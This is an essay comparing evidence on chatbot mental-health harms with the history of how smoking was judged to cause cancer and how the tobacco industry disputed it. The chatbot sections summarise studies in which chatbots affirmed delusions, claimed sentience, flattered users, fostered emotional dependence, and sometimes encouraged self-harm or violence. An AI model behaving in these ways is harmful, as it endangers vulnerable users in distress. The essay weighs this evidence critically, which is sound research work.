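Chatbots can't be tested on mice, so the closest counterpart to this laboratory work is to test a chatbot's replies. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send, covering delusions, paranoia, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganized speech. They paired each with a control message of similar length and structure but without the psychotic content. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to the free version of ChatGPT, the paid GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Clinicians who didn't know which version had produced a reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

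All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were about 26 times as high as for the control messages, and for GPT-5 they were about 9 times as high. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 for the free version, which comes from the same study's analysis of that version alone. The 26 comes from its analysis of all three versions together.

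Both figures are odds ratios, so a bad reply was less than 26 or 43 times as likely, although the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, suggests otherwise. If 5% of the replies to control messages fell short, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58% of the replies to psychotic messages did, which is about 12 times as many. That would still be a very poor result, but the ratio is large partly because an ordinary message is hard to answer badly. Shen and colleagues didn't test how a friend, a search engine or a crisis line volunteer would have responded to the same 79 messages, so we can't tell whether someone would be worse off asking ChatGPT than asking elsewhere.

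The researchers sent each message only once, in a fresh conversation. One of them, Amandeep Jutla, told Dolan that this may understate the problem, because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations.

### What a long conversation changes

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested whether a chatbot's replies get worse as a conversation goes on. One researcher played "Lee," a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then gave five other models the whole conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, as though the model had written the chatbot's side. They followed this with a test message from Lee, such as a proposal to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. Human raters scored the replies for risk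 from 0 to 3.

The same conversation had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast was already at 1.65 with no earlier conversation. But GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 more often challenged the delusion and urged Lee to get help once it had seen some of the history. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 instead drafted one asking them for support. A reply like that might help a real person, though nobody has tested that either.

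These results come from a single invented patient, and mostly from one reply per message. Still, two of the five models largely avoided dangerous replies, so long conversations don't inevitably produce them.

Most people who become attached to a chatbot are not psychotic, and *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations with users like these. One AI model played four characters, including a recently widowed retiree and a student whose roommate had moved out. In most conversations the character gradually treated the chatbot as more human, grew more attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In the control conversations it did none of these. The study ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models, and two other AI systems scored each of the chatbots' replies from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

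When the character did all three at once, six of the eight chatbots encouraged the relationship significantly more than in the control conversations. The exceptions were the two Claude models. The main judge and the simulated user were also Claude models, which raises the possibility of favoritism, but the other judge, an OpenAI model, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order.

The judges' scores differed much more on the size of the problem. The worst model's average score was 7.1 times the best model's with the Claude judge, but only 2.4 times with the OpenAI judge. Singh and colleagues also made 24 comparisons to test whether a particular kind of pressure, such as growing attachment, produced more of the matching kind of encouragement. The judges' results differed on whether the effect was significant in 10 of these, and in 7 they differed on whether the pressure made the replies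 better or worse. The ranking of the models is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the scores are not, and no human rated any of the replies.

### Chat logs from people who say they were harmed

Studying real conversations avoids the problem of invented users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people, many of them obtained through a support group for people who say a chatbot harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so an AI model labeled them. Its labels matched the majority view of human readers in 78% of the messages those readers checked.

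The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and more than 70% showed some form of sycophancy. After a message that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. The replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of those cases, but encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. Of the 82 messages about violence toward others, it discouraged violence after 16.7% and encouraged it after 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by confusion with the figure for discouragement.)

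These logs are good evidence that chatbots sent dangerous messages to real people in distress. But the study has no comparison group, and it left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Perhaps 70% of the messages to contented users are sycophantic too. Doll and Hill would have learned little from counting smokers among lung cancer patients if they hadn't also counted them among other patients. The link with conversation length is also ambiguous, because a declaration of love might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely to declare their love.

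The same group later used these logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, deleted the original replies one at a time and had each model write a new one. Of the original replies scored, 86.2% showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. With GPT-5.4 the figure was 15.6%. So a user having the same conversation with a newer model would probably have received far fewer such replies, at least at first.

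Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behavior with more history, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer in Nicholls and colleagues' test. Lee's scripted decline may have been easier to recognize as an illness than months of real conversation in which delusions were mixed with other topics.

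### The proposed spiral

Several researchers have suggested how such replies could make someone ill. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that often starts with ordinary use for work or entertainment. The chatbot proves helpful, so the user begins to trust it and confides more personal or unusual ideas. The chatbot affirms these ideas and may invent facts to support them. The user becomes more convinced and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also affirms. Meanwhile, the user sleeps less and sees fewer people who might object. The paper calls this a "bidirectional amplification loop," and others call it a spiral.

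Sycophancy is central to most versions of this theory, but the word covers both praising users and accepting their delusions. Nicholls and colleagues scored the two separately and found that praise was a poor guide to risk. Some of the most dangerous replies contained no flattery but took the simulation for granted and carried on from there. If acceptance causes the harm, a company could make its chatbot flatter users less without making it much safer.

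The chatbot's half of the loop is well supported, since both tests and logs contain replies that affirm delusions. To support the user's half, researchers would still have to show that such replies made people more certain of a false belief, and that this led to illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Olisaeloka and colleagues concede that the illness could equally come first and drive the heavy use, which then makes the illness worse.

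More transcripts alone won't fill this gap. Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *JMIR Mental Health* that people in very different mental states can write similar things. For example, a message about secret codes might come from a novelist or from someone who hasn't slept for four days. Morrin and colleagues recommend measuring how people change after a conversation, such as in their certainty about a belief, their openness to evidence against it and how well they sleep. So far, the chatbot evidence resembles the discovery of benzo[a]pyrene in smoke more than Auerbach's autopsies, because researchers have found something potentially harmful in the product but haven't traced the damage it does in users.

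### The lesson of light cigarettes

Tests of a product can also mislead because people use it differently from how it was tested. From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission measured the tar in cigarettes with a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by making tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air, and sold many of these cigarettes as "light." The measured tar in the average American cigarette fell by about two thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s.

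But to get their usual amount of nicotine, smokers took bigger and more frequent puffs, inhaled more deeply and often covered the ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers or lips. In 2004, Jeffrey Harris, Michael Thun and colleagues reported on more than 900,000 Americans whom the American Cancer Society had followed through much of the 1980s. Smokers of very low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filter cigarettes all had about the same risk of dying from lung cancer.

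The simulated user in CoMPASS is more flexible than a smoking machine because it responds to what the chatbot writes, but its instructions forbid it to genuinely change its mind. If the chatbot suggests calling a friend, the simulated user may say "maybe," but it has to keep pressing for a closer relationship. A real widower might call the friend, so in this respect the test probably makes chatbots look more dangerous than they are for most people.

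In other respects the test may make chatbots look safer than they are. Twelve turns are very few compared with months of daily use, and by the end of one 36-turn trial run, a Grok model was calling the user "my beloved". Real people who find one chatbot too strict can also compensate, as smokers did, by rewording the message, starting again or switching to a more permissive chatbot. A test that scores each model separately would miss this.

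Researchers may not be testing the chatbot that people use. Most tests send messages through the company's programming interface (API), which can behave differently from the ordinary app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios through both the API and the ChatGPT app, with research assistants copying messages into the app by hand. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When the researchers tested the same API version again two months later, the results had reversed completely.

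*DelusionEval* shows how large such gaps can be. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose source was known. When it answered the same messages again, its rate of delusional behavior was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers had picked stretches of conversation where the original replies were harmful, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply will usually be better. But the retest also lacked the app's hidden instructions and its memory of earlier conversations, so Moore and colleagues warn that it may understate some chatbots' delusional behavior in real use.

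Machine tests underestimated how much tar people inhaled from light cigarettes, because smokers craved nicotine and adjusted their smoking to get it. Tests with simulated users could either underestimate or overestimate a chatbot's harm, and improving the simulated user won't show which. Researchers discovered that the tar ratings were misleading only when they compared them with what happened to smokers. The closest equivalent for chatbots so far is the set of trials that varied a chatbot's warmth and then measured users' emotional health.

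## How scientists reached a verdict on smoking, and how chatbots fare on the same test

No single study settled whether smoking causes lung cancer. Hospital studies relied on patients' memories, cohort studies couldn't rule out an inherited trait that led people both to smoke and to get cancer, and results in mice might not apply to human smokers. A determined critic could find a gap in each kind of study, so someone had to judge all the evidence together, and three groups of experts did so between 1957 and 1964.

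In 1956 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal research institutes set up a study group to weigh 16 existing studies from five countries. Time magazine described it as a seven-man panel under the biochemist Frank Strong, and noted that its report contained no new evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) quotes the group's conclusion that the evidence showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that cigarettes were helping to cause the rise in the most common type of lung cancer. Surgeon General Leroy Burney was more cautious that July, saying only that the evidence was "increasingly pointing in one direction."

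In Britain, a committee of the Royal College of Physicians went through the other possible explanations one at a time between 1959 and 1962. The committee's original summary, reprinted in the College's *Forty Fatal Years* (2002), lists eight, including Fisher's inherited trait and Berkson's "self-protective" non-smokers. Another was that smoking only determined where in the body an inevitable cancer would appear. Another was that people who would once have died of tuberculosis were now surviving with lungs prone to cancer. That might explain why lung cancer was rising, but not why heavy smokers died of it at up to thirty times the rate of non-smokers.

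The physicians also listed four facts that seemed to count against their conclusion. Most smokers never got lung cancer, some countries had less of it than their cigarette sales suggested, the evidence on inhaling was contradictory, and nobody had given an animal lung cancer with cigarette smoke. They decided that none of these facts contradicted their conclusion, and that no other explanation fitted the evidence as well as "the obvious one."

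### The committee of 1964

In June 1961, four American health organizations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. His officials hesitated, and Surgeon General Luther Terry proposed a committee that would judge the science and leave policy for later. Some campaigners saw this as another delay.

Terry chose the committee's members from a list of more than 150 scientists. Medical societies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, helped draw up the list, and each could strike off any name without giving a reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, including Cuyler Hammond and Ernst Wynder. This ruled out some of the people who knew the evidence best, and the final ten included only one epidemiologist and one statistician. But the industry could hardly call the committee biased, since it could have vetoed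 any member.

In *Criteria for Judgment*, a chapter of its report, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health wrote that statistical methods "cannot establish proof of a causal relationship." A statistical test can show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a link between smoking and a disease, but not whether smoking or something else caused the disease. The committee called deciding the cause "a matter of judgment" and named five criteria to guide it, none sufficient alone.

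*Consistency* means that different kinds of study find the same link. All 29 case-control studies and all seven cohort studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Two studies of tobacco company workers had not, but the committee dismissed them because they compared the workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, rather than comparing workers who smoked with workers who didn't.

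*Strength* is the size of the relative risk, which the committee put at nine to ten for average smokers and at least 20 for heavy ones. *Specificity* is how closely one exposure goes with one disease. This criterion was awkward to apply because smokers were more likely to die of many diseases, but the committee answered that the link with lung cancer was far stronger than the others. The committee thought the evidence satisfied the *timing* criterion "at least superficially," because people took up smoking in youth and fell ill decades later.

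*Coherence* means that a causal explanation fits the other facts known about the disease. Lung cancer rates had risen after smoking did and were higher in men, and smokers' airways showed early damage. Across 11 countries, men's lung cancer death rates in 1950 also tended to be higher where people had smoked more in 1930 (a correlation of 0.73). American men had less lung cancer than expected from this pattern. The committee suggested this was partly because Americans threw away longer cigarette butts, 31 millimeters on average compared with 19 in Britain. That may be right, but a committee can easily find explanations like this for facts that don't seem to fit.

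The members knew that lung cancer had other causes, and none of them used the word "cause" in an absolute sense. Lipton and Ødegaard, in *Causal thinking and causal language in epidemiology*, argue that the members could have done without the word, because "smoking increases the risk tenfold" is already a causal claim and "smoking causes lung cancer" is only a vaguer version of it. "Increases" is indeed a causal word, so researchers can't use it until they have decided that the link is causal. Perlis and colleagues found more depression among people who used AI every day, but avoiding the word "cause" does not tell us whether daily use *increases* depression, which is what we want to know.

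### Hill's nine viewpoints

A year after the committee reported, Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the London hospital study, gave a lecture to specialists in diseases caused by work. The lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, kept the committee's five criteria and added four more: a dose-response pattern, a plausible biological mechanism, experimental evidence (such as whether the disease declines when people remove the suspected cause), and analogy with known causes. Hill called all nine "viewpoints" and refused to turn them into rules. None could prove a cause, and none was indispensable. He meant them to help decide whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect.

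Hill's best example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses. Based on national death rates, the expected numbers were about one and a fraction of one. Nobody had repeated the study elsewhere or identified the harmful substance, and years of animal experiments had given no clue. Hill still thought the proof of a serious hazard was good enough, because the excess was enormous and confined to the men who worked in the chemical processes.

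He also explained why many studies can agree and all be wrong. Suppose researchers ask surgical patients about recent upsets at home, and those with stomach ulcers report more than those with hernias. This could happen even if upsets don't cause ulcers, because a man whose wife has just left him must still go to the hospital with a perforated ulcer but can put off having a hernia repaired. Repeating the study would produce the same misleading result. Repeating one-time surveys of chatbot users could mislead in the same way.

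Hill also complained that researchers far too often conclude there is no difference when they have only failed to find a significant one. Readers could easily make this mistake with the small Replika trial described earlier.

Hill's last point was that the evidence needed before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because a mistake would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. By the same reasoning, a company needs much less evidence to stop its chatbot from praising a user's suicide plan than a government needs to ban companion apps for adults.

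### The same criteria, different cancers

To see how the criteria worked in practice, Parascandola and colleagues compared the verdicts on four cancers in the 1964 report with those in a 1982 report that used the same five criteria. They also pooled the case-control studies available to each committee.

| Cancer and year of report | Pooled odds ratio, case-control studies | Relative risk, cohort studies | Human tissue studies cited | Did the committee call smoking a cause? |
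|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, 1964 | 5.4 | 10.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Larynx, 1964 | 4.5 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Esophagus, 1964 | 2.4 | 3.4 | No | No |
| Esophagus, 1982 | 3.1 | 1.8 to 6.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Bladder, 1964 | 2.3 | 1.9 | No | No |
| Bladder, 1982 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.9 | No | No |

Neither committee called smoking a cause when the pooled odds ratio was below 3. The committees were not applying a cutoff, since they never calculated these odds ratios, and the 1964 committee did not call smoking a cause of esophageal cancer even though cohort studies had given a relative risk above 3. But the strength of the association clearly mattered a great deal, and more than its consistency. In 1982, the committee did not call smoking a cause of bladder cancer when 16 of 18 studies had linked the two, although 14 of 17 had been enough for cancer of the larynx in 1964.

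The verdict on the esophagus changed after only three more case-control studies, but the supporting evidence had improved more. Researchers had examined autopsy tissue from 1,268 men and found abnormal cells much more often in smokers, and laboratory work had shown that benzo[a]pyrene could enter the cells that line the esophagus. The committee had no comparable tissue studies for the bladder.

The committees applied their criteria unevenly. In 1964 they discussed timing and specificity only for lung cancer. They were also slow. Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four cancers, but by 1982 the committees still hadn't reached that verdict for bladder cancer, where the relative risk was about 2.

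### Are the criteria any use?

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, think that lists like Hill's give a false sense of method, and they offer counterexamples to nearly all of his viewpoints. Later-born children are much more likely to have Down syndrome, and the risk rises steadily with birth order, so the link is strong and has a dose-response pattern. But it arises because mothers are older when they have their later children, and the risk depends on the mother's age, not on birth order. Experiments can mislead as well. Someone who believed that swamp gas causes malaria could drain a swamp, see malaria decline and conclude that they were right, when malaria had declined because draining the swamp removed mosquitoes.

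Their deepest objection concerns strength, because a cause usually needs other causes to do harm, and its relative risk depends on how common those other causes are. Suppose a chatbot can set off psychosis only in people who have barely slept for several days. The relative risk would be high among students during exams and low among retirees, even though the chatbot affected sleepless people the same way in both groups.

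They accept only timing without reservation, since a cause must come before its effect. Even this test has limits. The 19-year-old believed in coded messages before he took up a chatbot, so the chatbot didn't start his psychosis, but his case isn't evidence about people who used a chatbot first.

Rothman and Greenland would rather measure the size of an effect, estimate every source of error, and look for facts that rival explanations predict differently. When researchers found more womb cancer among women taking estrogen, skeptics suggested that estrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who found tumors early. If so, women who had just started estrogen should have had the highest risk. But recent use was linked just as strongly to cancer among long-term users, so early detection could explain only a small part of the link.

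This is good advice, but somebody still has to decide when the measurements are convincing, and it helps if others can see how they decided. Parascandola and colleagues point out that the British physicians of 1962 called smoking a cause of lung cancer but not of cancer of the larynx, and that nobody can tell why, because the physicians gave no criteria. The American committee gave its reasons, so we can argue with each of them. Used this way, the criteria are questions that a committee has to answer in public, and they can't be added up into a score.

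### Chatbots on the same test

The table below applies the 1964 criteria to five suspected harms, using the best evidence from earlier sections. The last row gives a proposed grade from the Surgeon General's four.

| | Delusions in vulnerable people | Suicidal behavior | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Case reports from several countries and two searches of hospital records, without comparable non-users | Lawsuits, news stories and a few patient records | Trials found relief, no effect, or a small benefit from giving up AI | Interviews and reactions to shutdowns show strong attachment in some users | One-time surveys found a weak link; repeated surveys by Huang's and Perlis's teams did not |
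| Strength | Unknown for illness; odds ratio of 2.56 for elevated risk in Buck and Maheux's survey | Unknown | 0.10 standard deviations in Zhao and colleagues' trial | About 6 points more sadness at parting from a warm chatbot, in Kirk and colleagues' trial | Relative risk of about 1.2 in Perlis and colleagues' survey |
| Specificity | Some delusions grew out of chatbot conversations, but many patients had also lost sleep or taken drugs | Low; suicide has many other causes | Giving up AI reduced loneliness but did not clearly change mood | High; only users can miss a chatbot | Low; Chinese students who used AI for programming also had more symptoms |
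| Timing | Use came first in some cases, illness in others | Suicidal thoughts may come before the conversations | Folk and Dunn found firmer evidence that loneliness leads to use than the reverse | Attachment grew over four weeks of assigned use | Earlier depression predicted dependence, not the reverse, in Huang's survey |
| Coherence | Chatbots affirm delusions in tests and in real logs | In Moore's logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm more often than they encouraged it | People who gave up AI saw others more often | Interest in AI companions grew while enjoyment fell | Specialist chatbots can relieve symptoms |
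| Proposed grade | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate | Suggestive | Inadequate |

Four of the five harms get the same grade, but for quite different reasons. The next grade up is "suggestive" and the next one down is "suggestive of no causal relationship."

The evidence on delusions describes individual patients in detail but offers almost nothing to compare them with. It could be graded "suggestive" because psychiatrists can read what the chatbot wrote while a delusion was developing, and surgeons had no such record for a tumor. The argument for that grade is strongest for the narrow claim that chatbots can worsen delusions in people who are already ill, such as the man who cited a chatbot's advice when he refused his antipsychotic. But coincidence alone would produce more cases than doctors have reported, and nobody has compared patients' chatbot use with that of similar people who stayed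 well. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review whose search ran to March 2026, still relied mainly on case reports because researchers had published little else. Nobody has traced a national rise in psychosis to chatbots, which could be an argument for a lower grade, but a rise in a small group of heavy users would be very hard to see.

There is less evidence on suicidal behavior. The best reason for a higher grade is that some chatbots have encouraged self-harm in real conversations, and it would be surprising if that had never contributed to a death. But the same conversation logs contain far more replies that discouraged self-harm or suggested help, so chatbots could be preventing more suicides than they cause. Researchers have counted these replies but not the suicide attempts that followed, and neither argument is strong without those numbers.

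The evidence on loneliness conflicts. A randomized trial found that people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI, and Diel and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Together these findings make a respectable case for grading the evidence "suggestive." But the Replika trial found no difference, and companion chatbots relieved loneliness in several experiments. The trials also tested different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother may lose some human contact, while a companion chatbot may provide company for someone with nobody to call. If more trials confirm this difference, practical use and companionship will need separate grades.

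The evidence that chatbots cause emotional dependence is "suggestive" because researchers have changed the suspected cause and watched people respond. Kirk and colleagues found that people assigned to a warm chatbot became more attached to it than people assigned to a cold one. One could even call the cause obvious, since nobody can depend on a chatbot without using one, just as nobody becomes an alcoholic without alcohol. But sadness at the end of a conversation is much milder than a need that disrupts someone's life, and the questionnaires are poor. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, so its scale probably counts a good deal of ordinary use as dependence. A skeptic could reasonably choose "inadequate" until someone checks these scales against clinical interviews.

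The evidence on depression comes closest to showing no harm, at least for average users over a few months. Surveys that followed people over time found no effect of AI use or dependence on later depression, and using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month made no measurable difference to emotional health. These studies were too short to rule out harm that develops slowly and included few very heavy users, so a grade of "inadequate" still seems right. The best argument for a higher grade is that Perlis and colleagues linked depression to personal use of AI but not to use for work or school, though loneliness could also explain that pattern.

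The evidence of benefit is better than the evidence of harm. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials with 6,089 participants, in which conversational programs reduced depressive symptoms in the short term, but the improvement did not consistently last. Another meta-analysis, of 35 studies, found less depression and distress but no significant change in overall well-being. The claim that chatbots built for mental health care temporarily relieve depression therefore deserves a grade of at least "suggestive," which is higher than the grade for the claim that chatbots cause depression.

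### A check against the largest review

A review that Diel and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026 provides a useful check, although it did not use the four grades. They sorted 119 papers by subject and method, and most of the methods can't establish a cause. Of the 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 only tested chatbots' replies to scripted or simulated users. Of the 36 on dependence, 19 were one-time correlational studies, one followed people over time and one was an experiment. Diel and colleagues call the work on psychosis largely speculative, and write that nobody has studied whether bad replies damage users' mental health.

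This agrees with the four "inadequate" grades. The proposed grade for dependence is higher than their summary would support. The only experiment they count is the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial, which found no significant effect of the type of chatbot. They finished searching in November 2025 and don't count Kirk and colleagues' larger trial, on which the higher grade mostly depends. If other teams can't repeat that trial's result, the grade should come down.

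Their review didn't assess the quality of the papers, so its counts show how much research exists on each harm but not how good that research is. It also left out research on benefits, an omission that matters most for loneliness and depression, where the evidence points both ways.

None of the five harms would have come close to a causal verdict by the standards of 1964 and 1982. Buck and Maheux's odds ratio of 2.56 is below 3, and it corresponds to a relative risk of only about 1.8. A small relative risk doesn't rule out a causal verdict, though. Smoking's relative risk for coronary heart disease was only about 1.7, and the evidence was rated "sufficient" by 2004, after forty more years of research.

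### Smoking and mental illness

Even forty years may not be enough when the outcome is psychological. Smoking is much more common among people with depression or schizophrenia, and scientists still disagree about whether smoking helps cause either. The British physicians of 1962 noticed that smokers tended to be "more neurotic" than non-smokers. They also noted that smokers said cigarettes relieved their anxiety, and that this claim was difficult to test.

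Large cohort studies have not settled whether smoking causes schizophrenia. In 2003, Stanley Zammit and colleagues reported on about 50,000 Swedish army conscripts. After adjusting for other differences, they found that smokers were less likely than non-smokers to develop schizophrenia. In 2015, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied more than 1.6 million Swedes and found that heavy smokers were more than three times as likely as non-smokers to develop it. When they compared siblings who differed in their smoking, the heavy smoker's risk was still about double. Shared family background therefore can't easily explain the whole link, but some people may have smoked to cope with unrecognized early symptoms.

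Geneticists have tried to get around this with *Mendelian randomization*. Children inherit gene variants from their parents more or less at random, so researchers can compare people who inherited variants that make smoking more likely with people who didn't. Early symptoms of an illness can't change a person's genes. In 2020, Robyn Wootton and colleagues applied this method to data on several hundred thousand people and estimated that smoking roughly doubles the odds of both depression and schizophrenia. They also found some evidence that a tendency to depression makes people smoke more.

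But in 2014, Amy Taylor and colleagues had studied a variant on chromosome 15 that makes smokers smoke more, and found no sign in about 128,000 people that it increased depression or anxiety. The results may differ because Wootton and colleagues also used variants that influence whether people start smoking. Some of these may affect impulsiveness or the brain's response to stress, and so raise the risk of mental illness directly, rather than through smoking. This is Fisher's objection, and it is far more plausible here than it was for lung cancer. A gene that affects the brain could easily influence both smoking and mood, but it is much harder to see how a gene could cause a tenfold difference in lung tumors.

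People who quit smoking also tend to become less depressed and anxious than those who keep smoking. But people whose lives are improving may find it easier to quit, so this difference doesn't by itself show that quitting improves mental health. A cigarette can also calm a smoker just by relieving withdrawal from the last one. People can therefore honestly report that a product helps them even if it is causing the distress it relieves.

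The same difficulties affect research on chatbots. Depression and loneliness, unlike tumors, come and go, so it can be hard to tell whether they began before or after the chatbot use. They also change how people behave. Someone who feels low may talk to a chatbot more and see friends less, and then feel lower still. In that case low mood and chatbot use affect each other, and a study has to separate the two effects month by month. Low mood can also distort the evidence, because people who feel bad may judge their friendships and chatbot use more harshly than they would have a month earlier.

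Research on chatbots also has nothing like Auerbach's slides of smokers' airways. In every case Parascandola and colleagues found of a committee calling smoking a cause of disease, the committee had human tissue to examine, and the damage was visible whatever the smoker believed about cigarettes. To learn whether someone has become lonelier, a psychiatrist has to rely on what that person says.

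## How industry disputed the evidence, in public and in court

While scientists investigated whether smoking caused lung cancer, cigarette companies were paying to keep the question open. We know a lot about how they did this because lawsuits later forced them to hand over millions of internal documents.

On December 14, 1953, the heads of the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Wynder, Graham and Croninger published their experiment with tar on mice the same month. According to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, Liggett was the only major company to stay away, and the others decided to fight the evidence with public relations. A planning memo from the time is quoted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the industry's conduct. The companies agreed that none of them would advertise a brand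 as less likely to cause "you-know-what." Such an advertisement would have implied that other brands were dangerous.

### The Frank Statement

On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers under the name of a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). They told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health."

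Much of this was defensible in January 1954. The big cohort studies had not reported yet, and skin cancer in mice did not prove that cigarettes caused lung cancer in smokers. But the companies were already wrong to say that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. That was a fair objection to national trends but not to Doll and Hill's study, which compared patients in the same hospitals.

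Some executives may have been sincere. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many of them expected the claims about lung cancer to turn out false. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between lung cancer and long, heavy smoking. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist who had visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada reported that all but one believed smoking caused the disease. By the early 1960s another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, had called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence in their favor "scant." The companies continued to say publicly for more than forty years that the question was open.

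### Research that avoided the question

The TIRC, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded scientific research. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who had once run the organization that became the American Cancer Society. But most of the money went to work that had little to do with cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the council, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health, and most of those surveyed believed that smoking caused serious disease. The companies could point to their spending as a sign that the question of whether smoking caused disease was still open, even though most of the studies they paid for could not have answered it.

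Little also asked for evidence that nobody could provide. In 1957 he wrote that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges. In 1960 he testified in court that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke and that he had refused to run animal experiments because they were relevant only to animals. Without animal experiments, the only direct experiment left would have been to assign people to smoke.

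Lawyers also helped choose the research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines their role using documents from Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. Many of the documents came from an anonymous source. The D.C. Circuit describes "special projects" that the industry funded to get favorable results and to find witnesses for lawsuits.

Other scientists worked for the industry as consultants. The best known was Ronald Fisher, who advised the British manufacturers' committee while arguing that an inherited trait might explain the link with lung cancer. His case is a good reason not to treat payment as proof of bad faith. He already agreed with the companies, and nothing suggests that he privately believed otherwise. He also published his arguments and data where others could criticize them.

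The tobacco industry kept promoting the theory that smokers are constitutionally different from non-smokers after it had stopped being plausible. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, recommended that the industry promote it more. Thirteen years earlier, Cornfield had published his calculation of how common such a trait would have to be to explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer. Panzer also described the industry's strategy over the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it."

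The most famous statement of that strategy, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* explains that it was for cigarette advertisements with a defensive editorial text. The proposal is weaker evidence than people often assume when they cite it as a confession. Its author may have believed that cigarettes were harmless, since he also wrote that a public controversy would be a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health." Teague's and Rodgman's reports are much more damaging because they show what the industry's own chemists had concluded.

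### A higher standard for second-hand smoke

In the 1980s and 1990s, the argument moved to whether smokers were also harming the people around them. Second-hand smoke raises each person's risk much less than smoking does. *The Science for Profit Model* puts the relative risks for people who breathe it at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease.

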